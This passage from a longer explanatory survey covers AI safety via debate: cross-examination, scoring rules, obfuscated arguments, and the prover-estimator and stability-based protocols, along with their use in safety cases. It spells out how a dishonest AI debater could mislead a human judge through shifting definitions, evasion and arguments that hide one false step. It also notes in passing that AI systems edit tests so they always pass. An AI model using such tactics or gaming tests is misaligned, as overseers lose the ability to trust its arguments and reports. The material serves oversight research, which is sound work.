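Short statements about narrow points caused a new problem. Debaters find it hard to define a word exactly in 250 characters, and they can later claim to have meant whatever suits them. The judge cannot simply rule against every ambiguous debater, since honest debaters will be ambiguous too.

The clearest example came from a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble and floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water an object pushes aside, and "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or only the ice.

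Suppose the iceberg's ice weighs 90 kilograms, so it must displace 90 litres of water to float. At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of air are below the surface. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces 90 litres instead of 70, but the total displacement is still 90 litres, so no water spills.

Alice can use this ambiguity to escape any challenge. If Bob disputes that the displacement increases, she says she meant the ice alone. If he disputes that an increase makes the water spill, she says she meant everything below the surface. Each round covers only one of these points, so the judge may never see that Alice has changed her meaning. Bob could try to explain the switch, but in practice such explanations did not work reliably.

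The team's solution was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater each time they make a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question, with the question and reply each limited to 200 characters, and can show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it does not know which answer would help. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up the judge's time only if a debater quotes it.

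Bob asks Alice's copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. There are three cases:

- The copy usually says that it means only the ice. Bob then attacks the step from displacement to spilling, because water spills only if the total goes up.
- The copy usually says that it means the ice and the air. Bob then attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more, because the air does not sink but escapes.
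- The copy refuses to answer, or says that neither meaning is right. Bob rephrases the question to deal with its complaint, and if it still will not answer, he shows the judge that it is being evasive.

In the first two cases, Bob has a definite statement he can use. The approach is less certain to work when Alice's copy evades the question, and the team said only that it hoped it would. The judge would have to recognise the evasion, which judges had found difficult in free debate, although a question and a non-answer side by side are easier to assess than a long exchange. If Alice's copy will not say whether it accepts a claim, Bob can also quote the evasion when Alice tries to rely on that claim later.

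The copy also can't protect Alice by answering at random. The rules let Bob ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show. If the copy picks between two meanings by tossing a coin, the chance that all ten replies agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500. If it gives the inconvenient reply only one time in ten, Bob still has about a 65% chance of getting it at least once. An honest debater who sometimes words an answer carelessly could be hurt in the same way, because a dishonest opponent may also choose which reply to quote. One commenter on *Writeup* asked whether honest debaters would have this problem when they use a symbol in two senses, and thought that showing the judge the context would probably prevent it.

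Barnes had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan this was hopeless because nobody can prepare a reply to every question an opponent might invent. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked knowledge from later in the debate. Under this approach, a debater has to be ready to stand by a whole argument but only has to state the parts the opponent asks about.

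### From PSPACE to NEXP

The team also claimed that cross-examination increases what debate can settle in theory. Ordinary debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It can go no further because a computer can try every possible debate one after another, using about as much memory as it takes to store one transcript. With saved copies, the limit becomes NEXP, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Such a solution may be exponentially long, which is far too long to show the judge.

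To see where the extra power comes from, suppose Alice makes a false claim about the final state of a very long computation. In ordinary debate, she and Bob halve the computation as they halved the list of numbers, except that she describes the state halfway through instead of giving subtotals. This works if each state is short enough to write down, but Alice can describe a longer one only vaguely. Bob can still catch her in the first round. One exact halfway state follows from the start and another leads to Alice's false ending, so the two must differ in at least one bit, a single 0 or 1. Bob asks Alice for that bit and attacks whichever half her answer contradicts. After another halving, though, she has described both ends and the middle of the disputed stretch only vaguely. So many exact states may fit each description that Bob cannot narrow them down with a manageable number of questions.

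A copy of Alice saved at the start removes this freedom. Bob can ask it about any bit at any step, and it has no information about which part of the computation is in dispute. If it gives a consistent answer for every bit, Bob can proceed as if Alice had written out the whole computation, repeatedly halving it and choosing the faulty half. With about a million steps, 20 halvings leave a single step, where only a few bits matter. If Alice gives the same bits as her copy, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks the copy about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

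Bob must know what the copy will answer to know which half to attack. The team assumed that he would, because both debaters are copies of one model. But identical copies might concentrate on different things, and Barnes described to Filan a closer arrangement in which the debaters also share activations, the model's internal calculations. The theorem also depends on unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano considered their earlier hopes for real, limited debaters too optimistic, mainly because of obfuscated arguments, which cross-examination does not fix.

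The researchers also worried about training. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, but it has to agree with its own saved copies, and the debater, its opponent and the copies are all the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Both members of a team must make the same move or lose, and they can't secretly agree on one. Any reasoning that helps a player match their partner also helps the other team predict the move. The researchers thought that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down.

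### Doing without a copy of a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team devised two substitutes.

In one method, if Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that Bob did not expect, the debaters go back to the round in which she made the statement. Alice confirms what she meant, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. Once they get through a debate without going back, each could evidently predict the other's answers, and the effect is the same as if both had committed themselves in advance. The method relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. The team considered this acceptable for people simulating a game designed for machines.

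The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room, and the debaters write notes, which the judge does not see, about what they mean. If Bob suspects Alice has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, he can challenge it. Alice's partner reads the debate and the notes only up to the original statement, then answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

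The team had not tested this version, and a commenter on *Writeup* soon pointed out that Bob's partner would guess correctly half the time by chance. Any team with less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should therefore challenge immediately, even without grounds. A team with a 10% chance of winning could raise it to 50%. A second commenter called this flaw fatal and suggested putting a yes-or-no question to both Alice and her partner, with Bob winning if their answers differed, but admitted that Bob could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might disagree about it. By December 2020 the guessing had been removed. In the version that Barnes and Christiano describe, the partner sees only the debate up to the original statement and answers the questions in the debater's place, which gives the debaters a reason to write clear notes.

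### Conceded objections

The debate can end at the depth limit, or earlier if the debaters have no challenged objections left to pursue. When it ends early, the judge has to interpret what the debaters conceded and what they did not object to. The team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

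The team was "pretty sure" that this was wrong, and gave an example. Suppose Alice, who has the wrong answer, has a 10% chance of winning. She benefits from making any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, even if it is probably bad. Bob should challenge the objection only if doing so gives him a better chance of winning than conceding it.

Suppose the objection has a 15% chance of success. If Bob challenges it, the new round decides the debate, and he has an 85% chance of winning. If he concedes, his chance might fall only from 90% to 88%, so he should concede. The judge then assumes that she would probably have accepted the objection, when the real chance was 15%. But once judges read concessions this way, conceding may lower Bob's chance by far more than two percentage points, and he should challenge after all. Judges would then see fewer concessions of this kind, and their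 assumption would be closer to the truth. What judges can infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how debaters expect judges to interpret it. The team had no solution to this problem in 2019.

### Paying to continue

In 2020 the team tried letting a randomly chosen debater pick the subject of the next round. A dishonest debater could then ask the same question whenever they were chosen, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. A depth limit would stop the repetition but leave the dispute unresolved. Barnes told Filan that the team feared forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that always produces draws is useless.

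The solution was to require a debater to give up a small part of their score for each additional round. At the end of a round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses the subject of the next round. If both are, the system picks one of them at random.

Suppose a debater loses one point for each new round in which they choose the subject and gains ten for exposing a false claim. If Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a mistake three rounds away, he can lose three points reaching it and still finish seven points ahead. Alice can examine Bob's argument too, but if it contains no mistake, she never recovers the points she loses. The penalty also discourages the circular arguments that troubled Demski. Alice can repeat a circular argument as often as she likes, but she loses a point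 each time she chooses the subject and never reaches a claim that the judge will accept.

Payment also makes an early ending easier to interpret. When stopping was free, silence could mean almost anything. If neither debater will pay one point for a chance to win ten, neither can think that the next round has much more than a one in ten chance of winning them. Christiano drew a similarly cautious conclusion from silence in his discussion with Demski, that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. If the charge is too small, a dishonest debater can keep delaying, and if it is too large, an honest one may give up before reaching a distant mistake. The honest debater also has to know roughly where the mistake is, or it will be paying to guess.

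### Returning to the original question

When the last round decides the debate, a debater with a good answer can lose because of one bad supporting claim. In the July 2020 discussion, Christiano said that the team's newer, still unpublished rules treated this differently. After a round about a disputed claim, the debaters return to the question it came from and make new arguments, though one of them may now see that they should concede. A debater who made an untenable claim about the original question receives a penalty for it, in addition to whatever they won or lost in the narrower round.

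In the primes example, Alice would lose the round about the numbers between 5 and 10, and the debaters would return to the primes up to 10 and then to the primes up to 20. She could give up her total of nine or try to support it in another way. The narrower round ends questioning on one claim without ending the debate. This is fairer to an honest debater who makes a mistake, but it also gives a liar more attempts. The penalty therefore has to be large enough that a liar loses more from a series of failed claims than she gains from a lucky one.

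Christiano warned that his description was probably too short to be clear. When Barnes and Christiano summarised the structured format that December, they still wrote that whoever wins the final round wins the debate. It is therefore hard to say how much the team used the return rule, or whether it improved the verdicts.

### Scoring probabilities and partial honesty

Debaters often cannot be certain and should be able to say how likely a claim is, but a rule that only names a winner rewards them for exaggerating. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater's answer looks better. A debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to overstate its confidence.

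The remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the highest average score by stating the probability it actually believes. The rule the team chose compares the probabilities that the two debaters gave to what really happened. If the dishonest debater gave it probability d and the honest debater gave it h, the dishonest debater receives

log₂(d/h)

points, and the honest debater loses the same number. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.029 points. When it is false, the debaters had given that outcome probabilities of 0.01% and 2%, so the dishonest debater loses log₂(200), or about 7.6 points. Over 100 such claims, it would gain about 2.8 points on the 98 that are true and lose about 15.3 on the two that are false. It wins nearly every time and still ends up more than 12 points behind.

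Claims that depend on each other need one more rule. Suppose Alice's case requires both A and B to be true. Bob is confident that one of them is false but does not know which. If he gives each a 50% chance, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true, although Bob believes there is no chance. Under the revised rules, a debater answers each question as if the questioner's earlier answers were true. Bob still gives A a 50% chance, but because Alice has said that A is true, he assumes A when he answers about B and gives B a 0% chance.

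Scores of this kind may also help with a worry about assuming that one debater is honest. *Writeup* notes that a judge might reliably prefer perfect honesty to dishonesty without preferring a small lie to a large one. An untrained system will hardly ever be perfectly honest, so it might have no gradient to follow, meaning no series of small changes that each raise its score.

One commenter thought that a gradient toward honesty would appear anyway, because the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. Suppose that in each round Alice has a 20% chance of being caught in a lie and Bob has a 10% chance. Alice will be caught first in about 64% of debates and Bob in about 29%, and in the rest both will be caught in the same round. Bob therefore gains by lying less. The commenter added that this depends on judges punishing lies that have little to do with the question, since a debater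 who has been caught will argue that the point is irrelevant.

The scoring rule provides a smoother gradient, at least for stated probabilities. If the dishonest debater in the example lowers its estimate from 99.99% to 99%, its average loss per claim falls from about 0.12 points to less than 0.01, although it is still overconfident. The formula can't score a dodged question or a change in a word's meaning, so the judge still has to notice those.

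## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and protocols built to handle them

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had rules against evasion, shifting definitions and endless repetition, but they had also found a tactic in the physics debates that none of these rules could stop. A dishonest debater could support a wrong answer with a long argument in which almost every step was true, and neither debater could tell which step was false. The honest debater knew the argument contained a mistake but could not show the judge where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

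The problem undermines the halving method. When Alice gives a false total for a list of numbers, Bob wins because he knows which half contains the error. If he doesn't know, he has to guess, and the judge will probably end up checking a correct step.

### The factors of RSA-2048

The simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, which is much harder. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that no polynomial-time method for finding them is known, and that the security of RSA encryption relies on this.

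Bob, who is honest, says that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself. He reports the result of the test and supports the test in two steps, claiming that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right about such numbers. Alice says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. She picks a number X and argues that it has no prime factor below X and none above X.

At least one of Alice's claims is false, but Bob can't say which. If he could, he could do the same for smaller and smaller ranges until he found a factor. He can only say that his own argument is sound, so one of her claims must be wrong. Alice can likewise say that her argument is sound, so one of the two steps of his proof must be wrong.

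Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a proof about the test is much easier to check than a search for factors, so someone would have found any mistake in his proof by now. One commenter asked why the judge could not check every step of Bob's proof. Both points are fair, and they work because the two arguments look so different. The honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates looked much more alike.

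### Hiding one false step among a thousand

To build one of these arguments for an answer that may be wrong, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each of those two claims in the same way.

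This works because of how formal logic treats "if" statements. Let F be the false statement that Alice wants to defend, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. Alice makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, the second claim is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of the claims is therefore false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

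She can divide each claim again. To support A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". She supports her other claim in the same way with a statement C. She has now made four claims, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one.

After ten rounds of this, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, of which one is false. If Bob picks a side at random each time, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. He would need about 710 debates to have an even chance of reaching it at least once. In nearly all of those debates, the judge would examine a true claim and find nothing wrong with Alice's argument.

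As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could answer every physics question they were studying with a flawed argument whose mistake could be found only by going through every step. Their examples involved an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities at the ends of the branches differed by no more than about 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

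They also looked for signs that an argument is obfuscated. One possible sign is a mismatch between the argument and how the debater reached its belief, but honest experts can show the same mismatch because they often rely on intuition and have to construct a different argument for a layperson. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater's reason might be a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that one approach gets messy and another stays clean, which is hard to prove to a judge who has not solved those problems.

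### Why neither default verdict works

The judge still has to give a verdict when nobody finds a flaw. If she accepted the argument for that reason, Alice would win 1,023 of every 1,024 debates in the example above, and training would teach debaters to write arguments like hers.

The judge could instead reject any argument in which the opponent suspects a flaw. This would stop Alice, but an opponent can always say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, so honest debaters would also lose unless their arguments were short enough for the judge to check in full.

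The transcript barely helps her choose between these rules. The step she checks is always correct if the argument is honest, and correct 1,023 times out of 1,024 if it is obfuscated. If she starts out 50% confident that the argument is honest, seeing one correct step should raise her confidence to only 50.02%.

A better judge would ask whether the opponent should have been able to find a flaw if there was one. If so, the opponent's failure to find one is good evidence that the argument is sound. But the honest debater may not know whether the opponent should have been able to find it, or may know for reasons that a debate cannot convey.

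Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This is possible when the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in the class MA, whose solutions are short enough to write out and can be checked quickly by a judge who may use random choices. Earlier theorems had shown that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle problems in the much larger classes PSPACE or NEXP.

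### Evidence from language models

The practical evidence for obfuscation comes from debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revised in July 2026, still relies on the 2020 physics debates for its claim that obfuscation emerged naturally. Neither that paper nor Li and colleagues report an experiment with language models.

It is unclear how well the human results carry over. A commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments was told that nobody had tested this systematically, and that AI systems might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it.

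Li and colleagues mention that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured programming environments, for example by editing tests so that they always pass. This is evidence that models exploit weak supervision. But a second model can find an edited test and show it to the judge, so we can't infer from this cheating whether training on debate would lead models to write arguments whose flaws neither side can find.

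### Writing out the whole argument

One commenter on the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a formal protocol of this type, called doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

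The basic version works like the million-step computation described earlier. Alice must write out every step, and Bob can dispute only one, so he has to find the exact mistake. The judge checks only the step he disputes. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right. If Bob has no objection, Alice's answer stands.

Under this protocol, a judge can reasonably accept Alice's answer when Bob finds no flaw, because Bob can check every step in about the time Alice took to produce them. The protocol assumes he can predict what a person would say about each step. Alice cannot use her argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a check of more numbers than any computer could list.

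People sometimes disagree about whether a step is correct, so the full protocol uses probabilities. In one example, a researcher asks Alice to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

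This gives Alice a new way to cheat. She could shift a thousand probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point each, all in the same direction. No single shift would be large enough to detect, but together they could change her conclusion. The theorem rules this out by assuming that if no judgment's probability shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. This is a Lipschitz condition, and the protocol saves the most work when K stays small however long the argument is.

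The number of human judgments then does not depend on the length of the argument, but it may still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the written proof require about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one objection. The researchers chose these constants to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer. The result shows how the number of judgments grows, but it does not estimate how many a debate would need.

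A greater limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that submits a large software change. Under this protocol, the system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also expect that very capable systems may reach some answers through computations that can't be written out in a form short enough for a person to check, and their protocol does not cover these cases.

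### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, lets Alice expand only part of her argument but gives Bob an easier job. He does not have to find the false subclaim. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
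2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and the judge then decides the last subclaim.

In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with the one he gave before and she correctly said in which direction he was wrong. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Alice can also earn a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

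We can apply this to the argument with 1,024 steps and one mistake. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He gives each half of the argument a probability of 50%, each quarter 75%, and so on, up to 1,023/1,024 for each single step. These numbers are consistent with each other. If Alice says the probability for a single step is too low, she will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gain 1/1,024 of a point each time, but she will lose 1,023/1,024 of a point the one time she is wrong. Her average gain is zero, and she has already missed the reward at the start.

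If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob now wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares him to a programmer reviewing code, who may not be able to find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice has to provide enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if Bob doubts each of them.

This makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose she makes a true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 99%, as if exactly one of them were false. His probability for each subclaim is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain very little by correcting it. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities against an obfuscated argument, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

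The protocol therefore guarantees a reward only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the claim that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. A majority vote with a comfortable margin has a much lower ρ. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so an honest Alice can eventually recover whatever she lost while Bob was still lying consistently.

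Alice must find a stable argument and know the answer to every subclaim in it. If she has only a fragile argument, she will lose on average even when her answer is true. In effect, the protocol rejects an argument for a suspected flaw, but only when a few flaws would be enough to overturn it. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from making her argument fragile, because the guarantee against false claims does not depend on stability.

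Bob must give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth on average. The theorem shows that he can do this with limited computing power relative to Alice's, but the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice divides each claim into a handful of parts. The proof shows that a good enough strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, which nobody has during training, so training would still have to find it another way.

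The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. It used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others) instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. They also designed the next protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen.

### Making fragile arguments lose

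In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler game for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He checks whether Alice's argument is too fragile, and if it is not, he chooses a subclaim by lottery. Before they start, the debaters agree on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, on the number of levels d, and on the highest sensitivity they will allow, ρ. The game then has five steps:

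1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. If these answers, combined by the agreed rule, do not produce the answer she is defending, she loses immediately.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim in a weighted lottery. Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it, and they return to step 2.
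5. After d levels, the judge answers the last subclaim herself. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and otherwise Bob wins.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm needs to ask. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set B add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

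minimise Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B.

Bob draws each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. The smallest possible total is also the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable, so both protocols use the same measure of fragility.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with their social science agent, which has made a statistical assumption. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. We will suppose there are 99 such papers, and that Alice claims 66 of them meet both conditions.

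Alice needs at least 50 correct papers for a majority, so at least 17 of her 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, any 17 of them have a total weight of 1, and all 66 have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. The paper rounds the general case of a two-thirds majority to 4. With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice passes the check, and Bob picks one of the 66 papers at random. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of them are wrong, so his chance of picking a wrong one is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

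If Alice claims only 50 papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. She loses immediately, even if all 50 papers are correct and support the assumption. The table shows the result for other majorities.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Mistakes needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of drawing a mistake, if her conclusion is false |
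|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 65 | 16 | 4.1 | 25% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice therefore needs to claim at least 66 papers to win. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because a conclusion that depends on 50 uncertain judgments all being right deserves suspicion. The restriction is reasonable for a review of published papers but less suitable for a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions even if the rest of the text is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used contracts as an example for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out the whole argument and can defend it even if every step matters.

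The debaters' burdens also differ from those in the earlier protocols. Alice has to give a consistent and robust argument at every level, while Bob has to understand how her argument fits together but does not need to know which parts are false. A failed check ends the debate without settling whether Alice's original claim is true, because she may have been right but lacked a robust way to show it.

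### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose the debate has three levels, with 99 subclaims at each division and the same two-thirds majorities. Checking every subclaim at the bottom would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments, but the judge makes only one in each run of the protocol. If Alice's original claim is false, she loses each run with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so over 191 runs she has at least a 95% chance of losing at least once.

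In general, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run. To see why, suppose Alice is defending a false answer and passes both checks. At least one of her answers to the subclaims must be false, because correct answers would have combined into a correct conclusion. Correcting all of her false answers at once would change her conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive set and their weights add up to at least 1.

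The weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob's lottery chooses a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. Over d levels, the probability that she has failed a check or is still defending a false answer is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. If she reaches the end with a false answer, the judge's answer contradicts hers and she loses.

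Bob could find the weights hard to calculate, because the number of sensitive sets can be enormous when there are many subclaims. For a majority vote, though, the weights are easy to find because all the papers on one side count equally.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. In their proof, they consider a checker who can see the whole tree of subclaims, has Bob's honest help and can talk freely with Alice. The checker can learn the answers at the bottom of the tree only by asking the human judge for them, one at a time and at most m times.

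If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of bottom answers would overturn the original claim, yet a checker that asks m questions has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of examining it. To be right with probability 1 − ε whether or not those answers are false, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. In our example, the checker needs at least 53 questions to be right 95% of the time, compared with the 191 runs above. This assumes that all the bottom questions are different, since otherwise a checker could answer many of them at once.

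This lower bound also shows that the protocol can do little for the kind of argument that started the problem. When a claim requires both halves of an argument to be right, its sensitivity is only 2, so Alice passes the check with a limit of 4. But ten such divisions reduce Bob's chance of catching her to 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as by guessing. If she divides the argument into 1,024 parts in a single step, the sensitivity is 1,024 and she loses at once. The protocol saves effort only when the sensitivity is much lower than the number of subclaims. This makes precise Barnes and Christiano's 2020 claim that a judge could trust a large argument if it would take many flaws to overturn it.

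### Honesty as the best strategy

The two protocols for stable arguments also offer different guarantees about honesty. In the 2026 game, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. If Alice's claim is true and she has a robust argument for it, she wins by giving that argument, however Bob plays. If her claim is false, Bob follows the same instructions whatever she says and will almost certainly catch her if they repeat the debate enough times.

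Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For every dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her rewards low, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who sees the opponent's move first can always win, but the winning move depends on what the opponent played.

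Bob has to keep up with Alice as she changes during training, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues say that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. This is plausible, but they do not test it in their paper.

The 2025 guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, while the 2026 guarantee holds for each question separately. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the 2025 theorem can guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, but only if she has a stable argument for nearly every question and can answer all of that argument's subclaims. Each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

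### Human judgment as a black box

All three protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, meaning that the debaters and the judge can query it but cannot see how it produces its answers. Li and colleagues' lower bound depends on this assumption, so they regard relaxing it as one way to go beyond their protocol.

Famous theorems show that a judge can verify very long computations using a single untrusted prover, but they depend on knowing exactly how each step works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems fail when the computation relies on a black box, and that competition between two debaters partly makes up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, uses only one prover. According to Li and colleagues, this approach works if the result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, or if the judgments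 have a certain algebraic structure. It also requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can divide her claims as she goes.

The black box also leaves out human error. In the 2026 protocol, the judge's answer to the last subclaim is correct by definition. If she instead made an independent mistake 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have only about a 15% chance of winning all 191 runs. The designers could allow Alice a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose about two runs on average, and a dishonest Alice caught at the minimum rate would lose about five. They would need many more runs to tell the two apart reliably. If the judge always made the same mistake about a certain kind of question, more runs would not help.

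The 2023 protocol partly allows for this, because it treats each human answer as probabilistic. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. They also suspect that the protocol assumes too much skill from the debaters, since both have to predict human judgments very accurately.

The proofs also assume that the rule for combining subclaims always turns correct answers into a correct conclusion, and that people can easily verify this. They can for a long sum, but in the example of the 99 papers, somebody has to decide that a majority of the literature is a good enough reason to accept a statistical assumption, and nothing in the debate tests that decision.

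### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one in which debate provides part of the support, and their sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. The sketch starts with a claim about a system's safety and divides it into subclaims. Where the subclaims do not logically imply the main claim, the developer has to explain why they are enough to support it and address reasons the argument might fail.

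A theorem about debate can support only part of such a case. It may show that honest answers earn the highest reward, but it assumes that training has produced debaters who play the game well and that the people judging the last subclaims are reliable. The developer needs evidence for both assumptions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents its protocol as a contribution to the theoretical side of the sketch and says that many gaps remain, including systematic errors by human judges and the possibility that debaters hide information in their choice of subclaims.

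It also suggests treating different kinds of claim separately. Debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one mistake can invalidate the whole argument, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is unknown whether most important questions can be divided this neatly. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and that developers would need much better techniques before relying on it.

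## Human judges who question the debaters and choose when to stop

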